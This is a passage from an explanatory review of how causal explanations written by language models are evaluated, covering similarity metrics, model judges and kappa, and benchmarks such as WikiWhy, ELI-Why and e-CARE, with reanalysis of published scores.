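|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.375 | 0.318 | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.323 | 0.257 | 39.2% |
| o3 | 0.289 | 0.258 | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.242 | 0.223 | 57.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.207 | 0.188 | 40.9% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash has the highest similarity scores, but GPT-4o judged o3's explanations correct far more often than Gemini's. Across the five models, the ranking by BERTScore is almost unrelated to the ranking by correctness (a rank correlation of −0.1). On the other half of the questions, which are about better-known subjects, Gemini again scores higher than o3 on similarity but lower on correctness.

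Length is a likely reason. GPT-5.1's answers covered the accepted answers nearly as well as Gemini's, with a BERTScore recall of 0.42 against 0.48, but their precision was only 0.07 against 0.28. This suggests that GPT-5.1 wrote a lot that wasn't in the short accepted answers, though what it added could have been true.

Similarity scores can also rate a false answer above a correct one. One of the questions is why the German politician Katarina Barley wouldn't need a visa to travel to the United Kingdom, and one accepted answer is that she is a German citizen. The false answer "Because she is a Canadian citizen" differs from it by one word. A longer, correct answer that explains how visa rules work before mentioning her British citizenship would look less similar.

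Toroghi and colleagues conclude that evaluating causal correctness requires model judges. Their table alone doesn't prove this, because they report no human check of GPT-4o's verdicts. The two models it judged correct most often, o3 and GPT-5.1, also come from OpenAI, which made GPT-4o. Still, GPT-4o was at least judging causal correctness, and the difference of 24 percentage points between o3 and Gemini is hard to attribute to a bias toward OpenAI's style.

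Cho and Choi (2025), in *Evaluating Causal Explanation in Medical Reports with LLM-Based and Human-Aligned Metrics*, used both automatic metrics and human experts to score diagnostic reports that had to explain how findings led to a diagnosis. In a task with three systems, experts gave 0.783 to the system with the highest BERTScore (0.224) and 0.816 to the one with the lowest (0.099). Two language models acting as judges also ranked the experts' favorite first.

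The model judges did less well on a second task with five systems. Cho and Choi write that one system came first with both the judges and the experts, but in their table three others have higher expert scores. Both judges ranked one of those three last. The experts' scores for the five systems differed by only 0.012, so the systems may have barely differed in quality. The study covers few systems and gives no measure of how well the experts agreed with one another, so it is stronger evidence against BERTScore than for model judges.

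### Asking another model

How well a model judge works depends heavily on its instructions. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tests models on questions about images and videos, uses some of the strictest instructions. For each question, experts drew a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The judge receives the question, the tested model's rationale and a list of true-or-false questions based on the graph. For example, the judge might have to decide whether the rationale correctly expresses the causal relation between a target's position and the direction of a kick.

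The judge must rely on the rationale, not outside knowledge, and answer "false" if the rationale is ambiguous. For a causal relation, the rationale has to state that one thing leads to, affects or depends on the other; under the instructions, "mere co-occurrence is insufficient". A judge that follows these instructions should reject "air pollution leads to burning coal", which BERTScore would probably accept. But the judge still compares the rationale with a single approved account.

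Researchers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when most explanations are good, because a judge that approves everything will usually be right. A correlation can mislead too. If a judge rates every answer one point higher than people do, the correlation is perfect although the two never agree. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) therefore uses Cohen's kappa as well as correlation:

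κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. Suppose people approve 90% of explanations and a judge approves 95% at random. They will agree about 86% of the time, but kappa will be 0. Pairs of human raters in *Judge's Verdict* had an average kappa of 0.80.

Tang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 between a judge and a trained annotator on 320 items, with 0.83 on the questions about causal relations. That is as high as the agreement between people in *Judge's Verdict*, though on a different task. The judge in this check was GPT-5.4, but GPT-4o produced the benchmark's main scores. The result therefore shows that a model can score these answers much as a trained annotator does, but it is only indirect evidence that GPT-4o did so.

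Agreement tends to be lower when the judge's question is less definite. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses model judges to assess explanations of how parts of a language model work. Kappa was 0.86 for whether the explanation identified the right task and 0.75 for the quality of the description, but 0.48 for whether the plan for testing the explanation was sound. People also agreed less with one another about the testing plan, so part of the difficulty lies in the question.

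Explanations are even harder to score in law. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), language models judged whether passages that software had picked from a case were sufficient to explain the outcome. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best "fair", meaning a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4. The test used only 30 documents, and the models often contradicted one another on the same document.

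Model judges are often too lenient, but Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) consider three of them a reliable stand-in for people on one criterion, whether an explanation gives a clear causal chain. In their paper, *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, 12 people with a software background rated 24 explanations of why a program had failed, and the three models then judged the same explanations. On this criterion, the models' verdicts matched the individual human ratings 74% of the time on average, which Porbeck and colleagues describe as high agreement.

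But people had approved 78% of the explanations on this criterion, so a judge that approved everything would have matched them more often than the three judges did. Kappa, calculated from the published figures, is about 0 for all three. This doesn't prove that the judges were useless, because there were few bad explanations to detect and the human raters were unanimous on only 17% of the explanations. When asked about each explanation 12 times, two of the judges each gave the same verdict every time on 92% of them, so a judge can be very consistent without agreeing with people.

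Porbeck and colleagues also tested whether explanations with higher scores were more useful. They gave each explanation back to the model that had written it and asked the model to fix the program. In one set of trials, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded 89% of the time with the top quarter of its explanations, 34% with the bottom quarter, and 50% with no explanation. This is a promising way to validate a score because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. But some of the 12 bugs may have been easier both to explain and to fix, which would produce the same pattern.

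A stronger test is possible when exact rules determine the effect. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of why a rule system denied a request. In one case, a family applying for public housing has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact is enough for a refusal. A model explains that the family's assets are over the limit. This is true, but if the family reduces its assets and reapplies, it will be refused again because of the home. Because the rules are exact, software can check whether changing the facts cited in an explanation could reverse the decision.

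Arunkumar V gave three model judges 2,800 such explanations. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings did little to identify explanations that would help the applicant. The judges' AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, was between 0.56 and 0.62. Guessing would give 0.5.

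When asked whether changing exactly the facts in the explanation would get the request approved, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.92, but Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. Scoring an explanation therefore requires both a good question and an independent check of which judges can answer it.

The failure on the first question relates to Lipton's point that a good explanation cites what made the difference. The assets were a real reason for the refusal, but the outcome would have been the same without them. A judge of WikiWhy explanations could be asked a similar question, such as whether New York would have built the Second Avenue line if it had had the money. No set of rules gives the answer, so researchers would have to validate the judge against people's opinions again.

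An earlier question can also affect a judge's rating. GPT-6 Luna's rating of an explanation's overall quality had an AUROC of 0.94 when it came just after the question about approval, but 0.89 when Arunkumar V asked about quality alone. The judge apparently used the earlier question as a guide to what to look for. Porbeck and colleagues name two more biases, a preference for longer answers and a sensitivity to an answer's position. Changing the order of the answers helps with the second. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses two judges and keeps the lower score to guard against leniency.

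### Suiting the reader

A correct explanation can still be useless to the person who asked. *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can fit an explanation to its reader. It contains 13,392 "why" questions, which GPT-4 wrote and people filtered. Each question gets three explanations, for readers with an elementary school, high school or graduate school education. For "Why is the sky blue?", a high school student might want to hear that sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules, while a physics graduate might prefer to hear that scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength.

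In the first of two studies, people read GPT-4's explanations for 400 questions and chose which of three levels of reader each one suited, without being told the intended level. The majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the explanations seemed to be for high school readers. For comparison, the researchers picked explanations from websites for 40 of the questions, using Reddit for the simplest level and research papers for the most advanced. These matched the intended level 79% of the time.

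A readability formula gave similar results across all the questions. GPT-4 used longer explanations and rarer words for more educated readers, but the scores for the three levels overlapped heavily, mostly between high school and college difficulty. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish mechanisms from purposes. For example, a plant sheds pollen because the tips of its anthers dry out, or in order to reproduce. The share of GPT-4's explanations that described mechanisms rose slightly, from 55% for elementary readers to 64% for graduates. Both kinds can be good answers to the same question, but comparing them with a single reference explanation would probably give only one of them a good score.

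The second study, by Joshi and colleagues, asked readers about their own knowledge and counted an explanation as informative if it introduced a concept new to the reader and connected it to something the reader already knew. For people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level explanation was informative for only 19% of the questions. Across all groups, readers found explanations from websites about 20% more informative, in relative terms, than GPT-4's.

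By this standard, many of WikiWhy's reference explanations would fail with adult readers, because they state things almost everyone knows, such as that contractors need to be paid. WikiWhy tests whether a model can produce such statements, whereas ELI-Why measures what a reader learns. A model could do well at one and badly at the other, so a single score for "explanation quality" would hide the difference.

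The GPT-4 results come from a 2023 version of the model, so they are weak evidence about current models. The comparison also somewhat favors the websites, because the researchers who designed the study chose the website explanations themselves, and two of them had to agree on each choice. GPT-4 had only one attempt, with no follow-up exchange to establish what the reader already knew.

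## How well did language models explain the causes taken from Wikipedia?

When Ho and colleagues gave GPT-3 a cause and its effect in 2022, human raters accepted 66% of its explanations. When GPT-3 also had to find the cause, the raters accepted 14%. The version tested, text-davinci-002, was then OpenAI's most capable model but is now long out of date, so these scores don't show how well current models would do. Comparing the two scores still gives an estimate of how much of the benchmark's difficulty lay in explaining a cause and how much in finding it.

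### Finding the cause with Wikipedia at hand

Finding the right passage was easy. Ho and colleagues used BM25, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Its top result was the right passage for 81% of the questions. DPR, which uses a neural network to match meanings instead of words, found the right passage for only 34%, but it was trained on a different set of questions. Word matching also had an advantage because workers wrote each question from its passage and included full names. BM25 searched only the articles that workers had seen, not all of Wikipedia.

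A second program, Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), then read what BM25 had found and wrote down the cause. Ho and colleagues call the results "unsurprisingly high" based on an average BERTScore, given as 0.78 in the text and 0.827 in a table. That score is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-2's explanations got 0.773 on what appears to be the same measure and people accepted only a tenth of them. FiD's answers did share much more exact wording with their reference answers than GPT-2's explanations did with theirs (a BLEU score of 0.26 against 0.04), so FiD was probably right fairly often, though nobody rated its answers by hand.

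### Explaining a cause that the model already has

In the explanation-only task, Ho and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. They trained GPT-2 on WikiWhy's training set, going through it ten times. GPT-3 got no training, only a prompt with four worked examples. Three undergraduates then rated 50 explanations from each setup on several yes-or-no questions and compared each explanation with the reference:

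| Rating | GPT-2, cause given | GPT-3, cause given | GPT-3, "why" question only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (complete and satisfying) | 10% | 66% | 14% |
| Logically valid | 52% | 96% | 72% |
| Concise | 88% | 68% | 68% |
| Fluent | 86% | 100% | 90% |
| Better than the reference | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| No preference | 4% | 36% | 10% |
| Worse than the reference | 92% | 58% | 82% |

A valid explanation makes logical sense and contains nothing untrue, whether or not it explains the effect. At least 30% of GPT-3's explanations were therefore valid but did not adequately explain the effect. About half of GPT-2's explanations were illogical or false. GPT-2 did better than GPT-3 only on concision, because GPT-3 sometimes added needless details, such as a definition of something in the question.

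The students were fairly generous when they marked explanations as correct. They accepted 66% of GPT-3's explanations but rated 58% worse than the reference, which a paid worker had written, so at least about 24% were both acceptable and worse than the reference. The figures aren't exact. GPT-3's three comparison figures add up to 102%, and Ho and colleagues give GPT-2's share of losses as 94% in the text and 92% in the table. The students don't seem to have rated the references for correctness. That would have been a useful check, because 66% would look rather good if people accepted only 80% of the human explanations.

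The 13-point margin of error on GPT-3's 66% is too small to affect the comparison with GPT-2, but it does affect a finding about temperature. This setting controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. GPT-3 scored 66% when it always picked the likeliest word and 48% at a temperature of 1. Ho and colleagues suggest that explaining relies on assumptions built into the model rather than on the looser associations that come up at higher temperatures. They may be right, but the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance. GPT-2's score also fell, but only from 10% to 6%. Reporting the better of two noisy scores also tends to overstate a model's ability slightly.

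The preprint's F1 scores by topic show no clear sign that GPT-3 explained mechanisms in science better than the motives of artists and directors. GPT-3 scored 0.41 on the arts, 0.37 on science and 0.30 on music. F1 is also a poor guide to correctness.

### How much of the difficulty was in finding the cause?

The best-known WikiWhy result is 38.7%, which Ho and colleagues' abstract reports as the human-rated correctness of "GPT-3 baselines" on the answer-and-explain task. The score belongs to a pipeline in which BM25 found a passage, FiD read it and stated the cause, and GPT-3 wrote only the explanation. When GPT-3 had to supply both the cause and the explanation from the question, it got 14%. The 38.7% therefore depends partly on a search of Wikipedia and does not measure what GPT-3 itself knew about causes.

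A rough calculation separates the two skills. Suppose that an explanation can be correct only if it starts from a correct cause, and that GPT-3 explains a correct cause 66% of the time, as it did when it received one. Then:

share correct = share of causes found × 0.66

GPT-3 alone found the cause for about a fifth of the questions (0.14 / 0.66 = 0.21), and the pipeline found it for about three fifths (0.387 / 0.66 = 0.59). BM25 found the right passage 81% of the time, so if FiD never got the cause from a wrong passage, it would have stated the cause correctly for about 72% of the right ones.

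These estimates depend on the assumptions. The true shares are lower if the students sometimes accepted an explanation that began from a wrong cause, or if the causes GPT-3 could find belonged to well-known events that are easier to explain. For example, if GPT-3 explained 80% of the causes it found, it found only 18% of all the causes. But the true shares are higher if writing an answer and an explanation together made the explanation worse, which it might have. If GPT-3 explained half of the causes it found, it found 28%.

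Sampling error matters even more. If we allow for it in both scores, GPT-3 alone may have found from 10% to 43% of the causes, and the pipeline from 39% to 88%. The pipeline's advantage is still fairly certain, because its 25-point lead in correctness has a margin of error of about 17 points.

The validity ratings also suggest that finding the cause was the main obstacle. When GPT-3 worked from the question alone, 72% of its explanations were logically valid but only 14% were correct. Asked why New York deferred the Second Avenue subway, a model might blame a war instead of a lack of funds, and then explain quite sensibly that wars use up steel and labor. The explanation would be valid but would start in the wrong place. (It might even name a real cause that the worker hadn't chosen, in which case a strict rater would be marking down a fair answer.)

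In the preprint, Ho and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, that a significant part of the difficulty was producing the right answer. They dropped this remark from the conference version and instead took the validity ratings as support for chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning in small steps. The preprint's interpretation is better, because they would have needed to run GPT-3 without small steps to show that the steps helped, and they don't report doing so.

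The answer-and-explain score mostly measures whether a model knows or can guess a particular fact about New York, aluminum or the Eagles. The explanation-only score is closer to what WikiWhy was meant to test.

### Why did GPT-3 repeat the question?

GPT-3's typical mistake in the explanation-only task was to answer the question of why A leads to B with a reworded "B because A". For the subway, that would be "New York deferred the plans because it didn't have the money." Ho and colleagues don't say how often this happened, but they say it might mean "that GPT simply memorized the fact that [A] leads to [B]", without learning how.

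The mistake is poor evidence of memorization, because the prompt already contained both A and B, and a model can rephrase sentences in its prompt without having seen them before. The answer-and-explain results also count against memorization. GPT-3 could name the cause for only about a fifth of the questions, so it probably hadn't memorized most of the links, or at least couldn't recall them from the question.

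Ho and colleagues considered whether GPT-3 had just misunderstood the task and thought it had not, since its writing was fluent and it explained some hard items while failing on easier ones. But fluent writing doesn't show that GPT-3 knew what would count as an explanation, and a model that is unsure what the task requires may still do it properly on some items and not on others.

The four examples in the prompt may have misled the model. Ho and colleagues write that they picked these by hand and that none restates its cause and effect, but at least two, the red maple and aluminum examples, come close. The aluminum example ends by saying that the price changed "because the technology improved the process", although the cause already mentions advances in technology. A model that imitated these examples closely would produce near-restatements.

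Better examples in the prompt might have raised GPT-3's score. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a few human-written explanations and had it explain the answers to classification problems. They found that better-written examples led to better explanations. People often preferred GPT-3's explanations to the ones that paid workers had written for existing datasets, whereas WikiWhy's raters usually preferred the workers' versions. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show what GPT-3 would have scored on WikiWhy with a better prompt. But Ho and colleagues report results for only one set of examples, so the 66% score applies only to that prompt.

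GPT-3 may also have been able to state the mechanism but lacked a clear instruction to do so. WikiWhy's workers were explicitly told not to rephrase "cause leads to effect", but the printed examples for GPT-3 include nothing like this. *LEGO* (He, Cao and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on this from slightly newer models. In the LEGO system, language models play five roles. Two ask questions about the cause and the effect, a third answers, and a fourth writes the explanation. The fifth, a critic, reports whether the explanation merely repeats the cause and effect, and suggests common knowledge that could fill the gap.

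One item is about two railways, the Lynton & Barnstaple and the Walhalla Goldfields, which signed a twinning agreement because they were similar and wanted to cooperate and exchange volunteers. GPT-3.5 restated this at first, and again after one round of criticism. After the second round, it added that organizations often form partnerships with similar groups to improve collaboration. In another item, negotiators barred the Irish party Sinn Féin from talks in 1996 because the Irish Republican Army had not resumed its ceasefire. GPT-3.5 again restated this at first, then added that negotiations require trust and security.

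The critic supplied the point about trust, but in this version of LEGO the critic was also GPT-3.5, so the model had the relevant knowledge and hadn't used it in its first attempt. Ho and colleagues describe a different failure to explain, in which the model has knowledge of the link but not of the mechanism. Text-davinci-003, an older model, received the same kind of criticism on the railway item and only replaced a few words with synonyms. It may have lacked the knowledge or failed to interpret the criticism. Two or three published examples are too few to show which is more common, and the GPT-3 in the original study was older still.

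Researchers could have tested this more directly by asking GPT-3 about the missing statement on its own. If it answered that contractors need to be paid but left this out when explaining the subway delay, it had the knowledge and didn't apply it. If it got the separate question wrong, the explanation that it lacks common sense would be much stronger.

### When the reference may be the problem

Some items leave little to explain. The stated cause already includes the railways' wish to cooperate, so restating it is close to a full answer. The reference explanation is that railways with similar goals improve their chance of success "by creating a joint venture", but a twinning agreement isn't a joint venture. Bad items could account for some of the models' failures. Si and colleagues discarded 21% of WikiWhy's pairs when they reused the dataset, though many of the discarded pairs may have been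 sound.

An item about the Ming treasure voyages, a series of Chinese naval expeditions, is a more serious case. The cause is that the fleet of the seventh voyage was sailing home under favorable conditions, with the southwest monsoon behind it. The effect is that it didn't stop at Ceylon or southern India. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 both explained that the fleet was making good time and had no need to stop. The reference explanation is that a monsoon was striking the area and the fleet wanted to avoid the storm.

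He and colleagues use this as their main example of a "spurious causal association", meaning that the models linked favorable conditions to a fast voyage without good reason. But the models' answer fits the stated cause better than the reference answer does, since a dangerous storm is not a favorable condition. The dates in the paper are also evidence against the storm. The fleet left Hormuz, in the Persian Gulf, on 9 March 1433 and reached the Chinese capital on 22 July, and He and colleagues put the start of the monsoon rains in June. Ceylon is much nearer to Hormuz than to China, so the fleet had probably passed it weeks before the rains began.

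After its rounds of criticism, LEGO replaced the answer about good time with one about storms. The new answer was closer to the reference but quite possibly less accurate. This is only one item, but the same problem can arise wherever workers guessed when writing the reference explanations, because a system can improve its score by learning to make the same guesses.

### The results from 2023, and none since

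He and colleagues also ran the explanation-only task on 50 explanations per setup, with the same four examples and three raters. They give these results alongside the original GPT-3 score:

| System | Correct | Concise | Worse than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-002), from 2022 | 66.0% | 68.0% | 58.0% |
| Text-davinci-003 | 67.3% | 70.0% | 48.0% |
| Text-davinci-003 in LEGO | 70.6% | 66.0% | 47.4% |
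| GPT-3.5 | 71.3% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| GPT-3.5 with Wikipedia search | 72.6% | 53.3% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 in LEGO | 75.3% | 50.6% | 44.8% |

The samples are too small for LEGO's 75.3% to be significantly higher than the other results, though He and colleagues describe it that way. LEGO's lead over plain GPT-3.5 is equivalent to two explanations out of 50, and even its 9-point lead over the original GPT-3 has a margin of error of about 18 points. The original GPT-3 was also rated by different people, who may have been stricter or more lenient. The order of the systems is plausible, but the table doesn't establish it.

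It is clearer that GPT-3.5 wrote more than it needed to, since only about half of its explanations were concise. Extra sentences can help a model cover the missing step but can also make a thin explanation look complete. The raters agreed well on whether they preferred an explanation to its reference (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.76 to 0.84), but He and colleagues do not report agreement on correctness.

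They also looked at the errors in GPT-3.5's explanations, using a random sample of 50 entries. The two most common problems, missing common knowledge and repeating the cause and effect, together made up 54% of the errors. Because they combined the two, readers can't tell how often GPT-3.5 merely repeated the cause and effect. If the sample included correct explanations at the usual rate, it contained only about 14 errors, and the 54% represents seven or eight of them.

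He and colleagues left out GPT-4 because of its cost. *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?* (2023) had GPT-4 write causal explanations, but for e-CARE, whose explanations are general principles. Neither study repeated WikiWhy's answer-and-explain task, so there are no newer results to compare with the 14% and 38.7% from 2022.

There seem to be no published WikiWhy results for any model released in 2024, 2025 or 2026, so the published scores don't describe current models. The project's public repository has no leaderboard, and its list of updates ends in April 2023. The nearest recent test is by Toroghi and colleagues. Its "why" questions also require the model to find the cause, but the test uses different questions and a different judge, so its scores can't be converted into WikiWhy scores.

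## What if each explanation must be a general principle?

WikiWhy's workers started with an event and then explained it. Du and colleagues reversed this order when they built e-CARE in 2022, giving workers a general statement and asking for a cause and an effect that it would explain. The item about Tom, who burns his fingers on a copper block, began with the statement that copper is a good thermal conductor. The dataset has 21,324 cause-effect pairs. A model can answer a multiple-choice question about each pair, or read the pair and write the explanation.

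A general statement can explain more than one event. In another e-CARE item, a computer gets rid of heat poorly, so its designers add copper tubes. Copper's conductivity explains both this choice and Tom's burn. "The heat travelled through the block to Tom's hand" is a good explanation of the burn, but it doesn't explain the copper tubes. To write the general statement, a model has to pick out the feature of the event that mattered, here the metal's conductivity rather than the block's shape. Conductivity also passes Lipton's test if the alternative is a wooden block, which Tom could have held for longer.

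However, a principle can leave out steps that a chain would include. The copper statement omits the fact that heat damages skin, and Du and colleagues say they wanted plausible explanations rather than complete ones. Some of their principles barely explain anything. In one item, pneumonia spread through an area and many people died of it. The principle given, that pneumonia is the most common infectious disease leading to death, only restates that link on a larger scale.

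e-CARE excludes statements about named people and places, so every explanation has to be general. WikiWhy also includes general statements, such as "contractors need to be compensated", but its workers could write about one director's reputation or one university's politics too.

### Writing events to fit the statements

The statements came from GenericsKB, a collection of sentences such as "Trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere". Du and colleagues kept the 1% with the highest quality scores. They then removed sentences that had a connective or more than 20 words, because workers struggled with these. They also removed sentences that only put a thing in a category, such as "a monkey is a kind of mammal". This left 19,746 candidates.

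Each candidate statement went to one to three workers. Workers could decline if they couldn't think of a suitable cause and effect, and Du and colleagues discarded a statement if three workers had failed to write a pair for it. This left 13,048 different explanations for the 21,324 pairs.

To make a question, software chose at random whether to ask for the cause or the effect. The same worker then wrote a wrong option as close as possible to the right one. The instructions illustrated some mistakes using the example of Jerry, who has cancer and therefore consults many oncologists. "Jerry consulted many traditional herbalists" is a poor wrong option, because a man with cancer might well do that. Adding "not" to the right answer is also a mistake, because it makes the question too easy.

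Inventing events to illustrate a principle avoids a problem that WikiWhy had with real people, because nobody has to guess why a fictional person like Tom did something. But someone who invents an event to illustrate conductivity has no reason to add other causes, whereas a real event like Lewis's car crash has several. e-CARE therefore tests whether a model can recognize a principle in a case written to illustrate it, which is probably easier than finding the principle in a historical event with several causes.

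### Replacing the wrong options that were too easy

When people write wrong answers, they tend to leave accidental clues. If workers often made the wrong option shorter or vaguer than the right one, for instance, a model could learn to pick the longer or more specific option without reading the rest of the question. Du and colleagues dealt with this through adversarial filtering, in which a model finds the easy wrong options and software replaces them:

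1. Software splits the questions at random into two parts.
2. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, learns from the first part to tell right options from wrong ones.
3. For each question in the second part, the software draws 20 other wrong options from anywhere in the dataset, and RoBERTa scores how plausible each would be as an answer.
4. The software may then replace the existing wrong option with the one that RoBERTa finds hardest to tell from the right answer. The chance of a replacement is close to 100% at first and falls in later rounds.
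5. The process starts again with a new random split, for 25 rounds.

As a check, Du and colleagues trained three models on the two options alone, without the event the question was about. These models scored 54% to 56% on the test set, where guessing would give 50%. With 4,264 test questions, the margin of error is only about 1.5 points, so a few clues must remain in the options. Du and colleagues don't give the scores from before the filtering, so it is unclear how much the filtering helped.

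They conclude that a model must now understand the causal relationship to answer correctly, but this doesn't follow. The check rules out clues within the options, but a model could still answer correctly by using a surface association between the event and the right option, such as the link between "fire" and "burnt".

Filtering can also introduce errors, because a replacement option was written for another question and its writer never considered whether it would be wrong for this one. The filter also favors options that RoBERTa scores as plausible, including any that happen to be correct.

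Such errors can't be very common, because people did well on the filtered questions. Three people answered each of 200 questions, with "none of the above" as an extra choice, and got 92% right. In a separate check of 200 explanations, volunteers judged 89.5% to be valid, meaning the statement could explain the cause-effect pair. Agreement was high in both checks, with a kappa of 0.94 for the questions and 0.83 for the explanations. These checks are better documented than those WikiWhy had for its reference explanations.

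The division into training and test sets is less satisfactory. Du and colleagues count 10,491 different explanations in the training set and 3,814 in the test set, but only 13,048 in the whole dataset. At least 1,257 explanations, a third of those in the test set, must therefore be in both. A model trained on e-CARE may be asked to write an explanation that appeared word for word in its training data.

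### The first results

The best model on the multiple-choice questions in 2022 was BERT, a small model from 2018, with 75.4%. The paper's text lists ALBERT as the best, with 73.9%, but its table shows BERT ahead. Du and colleagues note that ALBERT scored 86% on COPA, an older test that also offers two options, and suggest that COPA was easier partly because of its accidental clues. But BERT did worse on COPA, scoring 70%. Models also had far fewer COPA questions to learn from, so the difference in scores is weak evidence of which test has more clues.

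Writing the explanations was much harder. After GPT-2 was trained on e-CARE, human raters judged 20% of its explanations valid. In one item, Tom wants to prevent cancer, so his doctor tells him to eat more food containing vitamin C. GPT-2 wrote that vitamin C is an amino acid found in many foods. Vitamin C isn't an amino acid, and the statement wouldn't explain the doctor's advice even if it were true.

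Du and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 to do both tasks, choosing an option and then explaining the choice. Its explanations were valid 26.5% of the time instead of 20%, and its accuracy on the questions rose from 69.5% to 71.1%. The improvement in the explanations could easily be due to chance, because raters saw only 200 from each version and the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points.

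They also argue that learning to explain made the model more stable. To test this, they slightly changed the numbers that represent each word inside both versions, in the direction that would increase errors most. Accuracy fell by 6.4 points for the version trained only on the questions and by 5.5 points for the version trained on both tasks.

This is weak evidence because the 0.9-point difference amounts to about 39 of 4,264 questions, and Du and colleagues report only one kind of attack and no repeated training runs. The version that learned to explain also went through its training data five times, compared with three for the other, so the extra training may have helped. A better comparison would train a third version for just as long on explanations shuffled among the questions. If that version were equally stable, the content of the explanations would not be the reason.

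The attack also has little to do with causes. It produces inputs that don't correspond to any sentence, whereas a person who understands conductivity should be able to handle a change in the situation, such as a wooden block replacing the copper one.

### Larger models explain well when asked "why?"

A year later, much larger models were writing explanations that people usually accepted. Gao and colleagues, in *Is ChatGPT a Good Causal Reasoner?*, tested four OpenAI models on causal tasks and report human grades for the e-CARE explanations of three of them. They also trained two smaller models, LLaMA 7B and FLAN-T5 11B, on the dataset. Here are their results alongside the earlier ones:

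| Writer | Trained on e-CARE? | Explanations judged valid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes | 20% |
| GPT-2, trained on both tasks | Yes | 26.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | Yes | 63% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | Yes | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 82% |
| Text-davinci-003 | No | 83% |
| GPT-4 | No | 85% |
| Human reference explanations | – | 89.5% |

Gao and colleagues graded 100 explanations from each OpenAI model, so the margin of error is about 7 points. The three models are therefore tied, and GPT-4 may have done as well as the people, though different raters graded the human explanations.

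The more serious problem is that the OpenAI models had a different task. They were given the cause and the effect and asked to explain why one can lead to the other, but they weren't asked for a general principle. In one example from Gao and colleagues, an assailant strikes a man on the head and he falls unconscious. The explanation is that the blow disrupted his brain. This is a step in one event, like those in WikiWhy, and a grader would rightly accept it. The models trained on e-CARE had instead learned to write short general statements. The 85% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could explain simple invented events, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4 could find the principle behind them.

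The OpenAI models also wrote longer answers, which may have helped their grades. Gao and colleagues describe these answers as more complete and detailed, and say that LLaMA and FLAN-T5 sometimes just repeated the events.

These 2023 grades seem to be the latest that people have given to e-CARE explanations. All the models in the table are now far behind the best ones. GPT-4 was already close to the human score, so a new round of grading would probably need harder items.

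### Does a model that has the principle use it?

In e-CARE, up to three questions share each principle, so it can test whether a model that correctly answers the question about the copper block also correctly answers the one about the copper tubes. Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of test in *Meaningful Learning*, using the 13,045 questions that share a principle with at least one other. They counted a principle as grasped only if the model answered all of its questions correctly. GPT-3.5 got 83% of the questions right but grasped only 66% of the 5,608 principles. Xiong and colleagues take this gap as a sign that models can answer questions without capturing the general facts behind them.

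The gap doesn't show this, because any score falls when a model has to get two or three answers right instead of one. Suppose GPT-3.5 had an 83.25% chance of answering each question correctly, regardless of its other answers. It would get every question right for 69% of the principles with two questions and 58% of those with three. Given the mix of principles in the data, its expected score is about 65.5%, and its actual score was 66.1%. The same calculation comes within 2.5 points of the actual score for each of the other four models.

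If the models' success depended on whether they had learned the principle, their right answers would cluster, with all the copper questions right or all of them wrong. There was almost no clustering, so getting the question about burnt fingers right barely predicted getting the one about copper tubes right. The models may have been answering each question from its own details. Or they may have learned nearly all the principles and failed for unrelated reasons, such as a faulty wrong option.

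Xiong and colleagues report that people answer 92% of the questions correctly and grasp 89.9% of the principles, which would be clear clustering. They cite a paper by Du and colleagues for both figures, but the second isn't in it, so the comparison with people is doubtful.

They also asked models directly whether they knew each principle. GPT-3.5 gave a positive answer for 77% of them. Orca-2 13B, a smaller model, did so for only 13%, yet it answered 80% of the questions correctly. Orca-2 may not have needed the principles to answer, but because they are common facts, it seems more likely that asking a model what it knows is a poor way to find out.

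A model can also produce a principle more simply, by remembering it. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that models may have seen e-CARE's source statements during training. This is quite likely, because GenericsKB took its sentences from existing text.

### Seeing causes that aren't there

Gao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT, their name for all four OpenAI models, is "not a good causal reasoner, but a good causal explainer". The first half rests on tests in which the model had to decide whether one event caused another. For e-CARE, they turned each question into two yes-or-no questions, one with the right option and one with the wrong option:

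| Model | Causal pairs identified | Non-causal pairs identified | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-davinci-002 | 18.5% | 95.2% | 56.8% |
| Text-davinci-003 | 41.0% | 86.4% | 63.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.5% | 66.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.8% | 57.5% | 71.2% |

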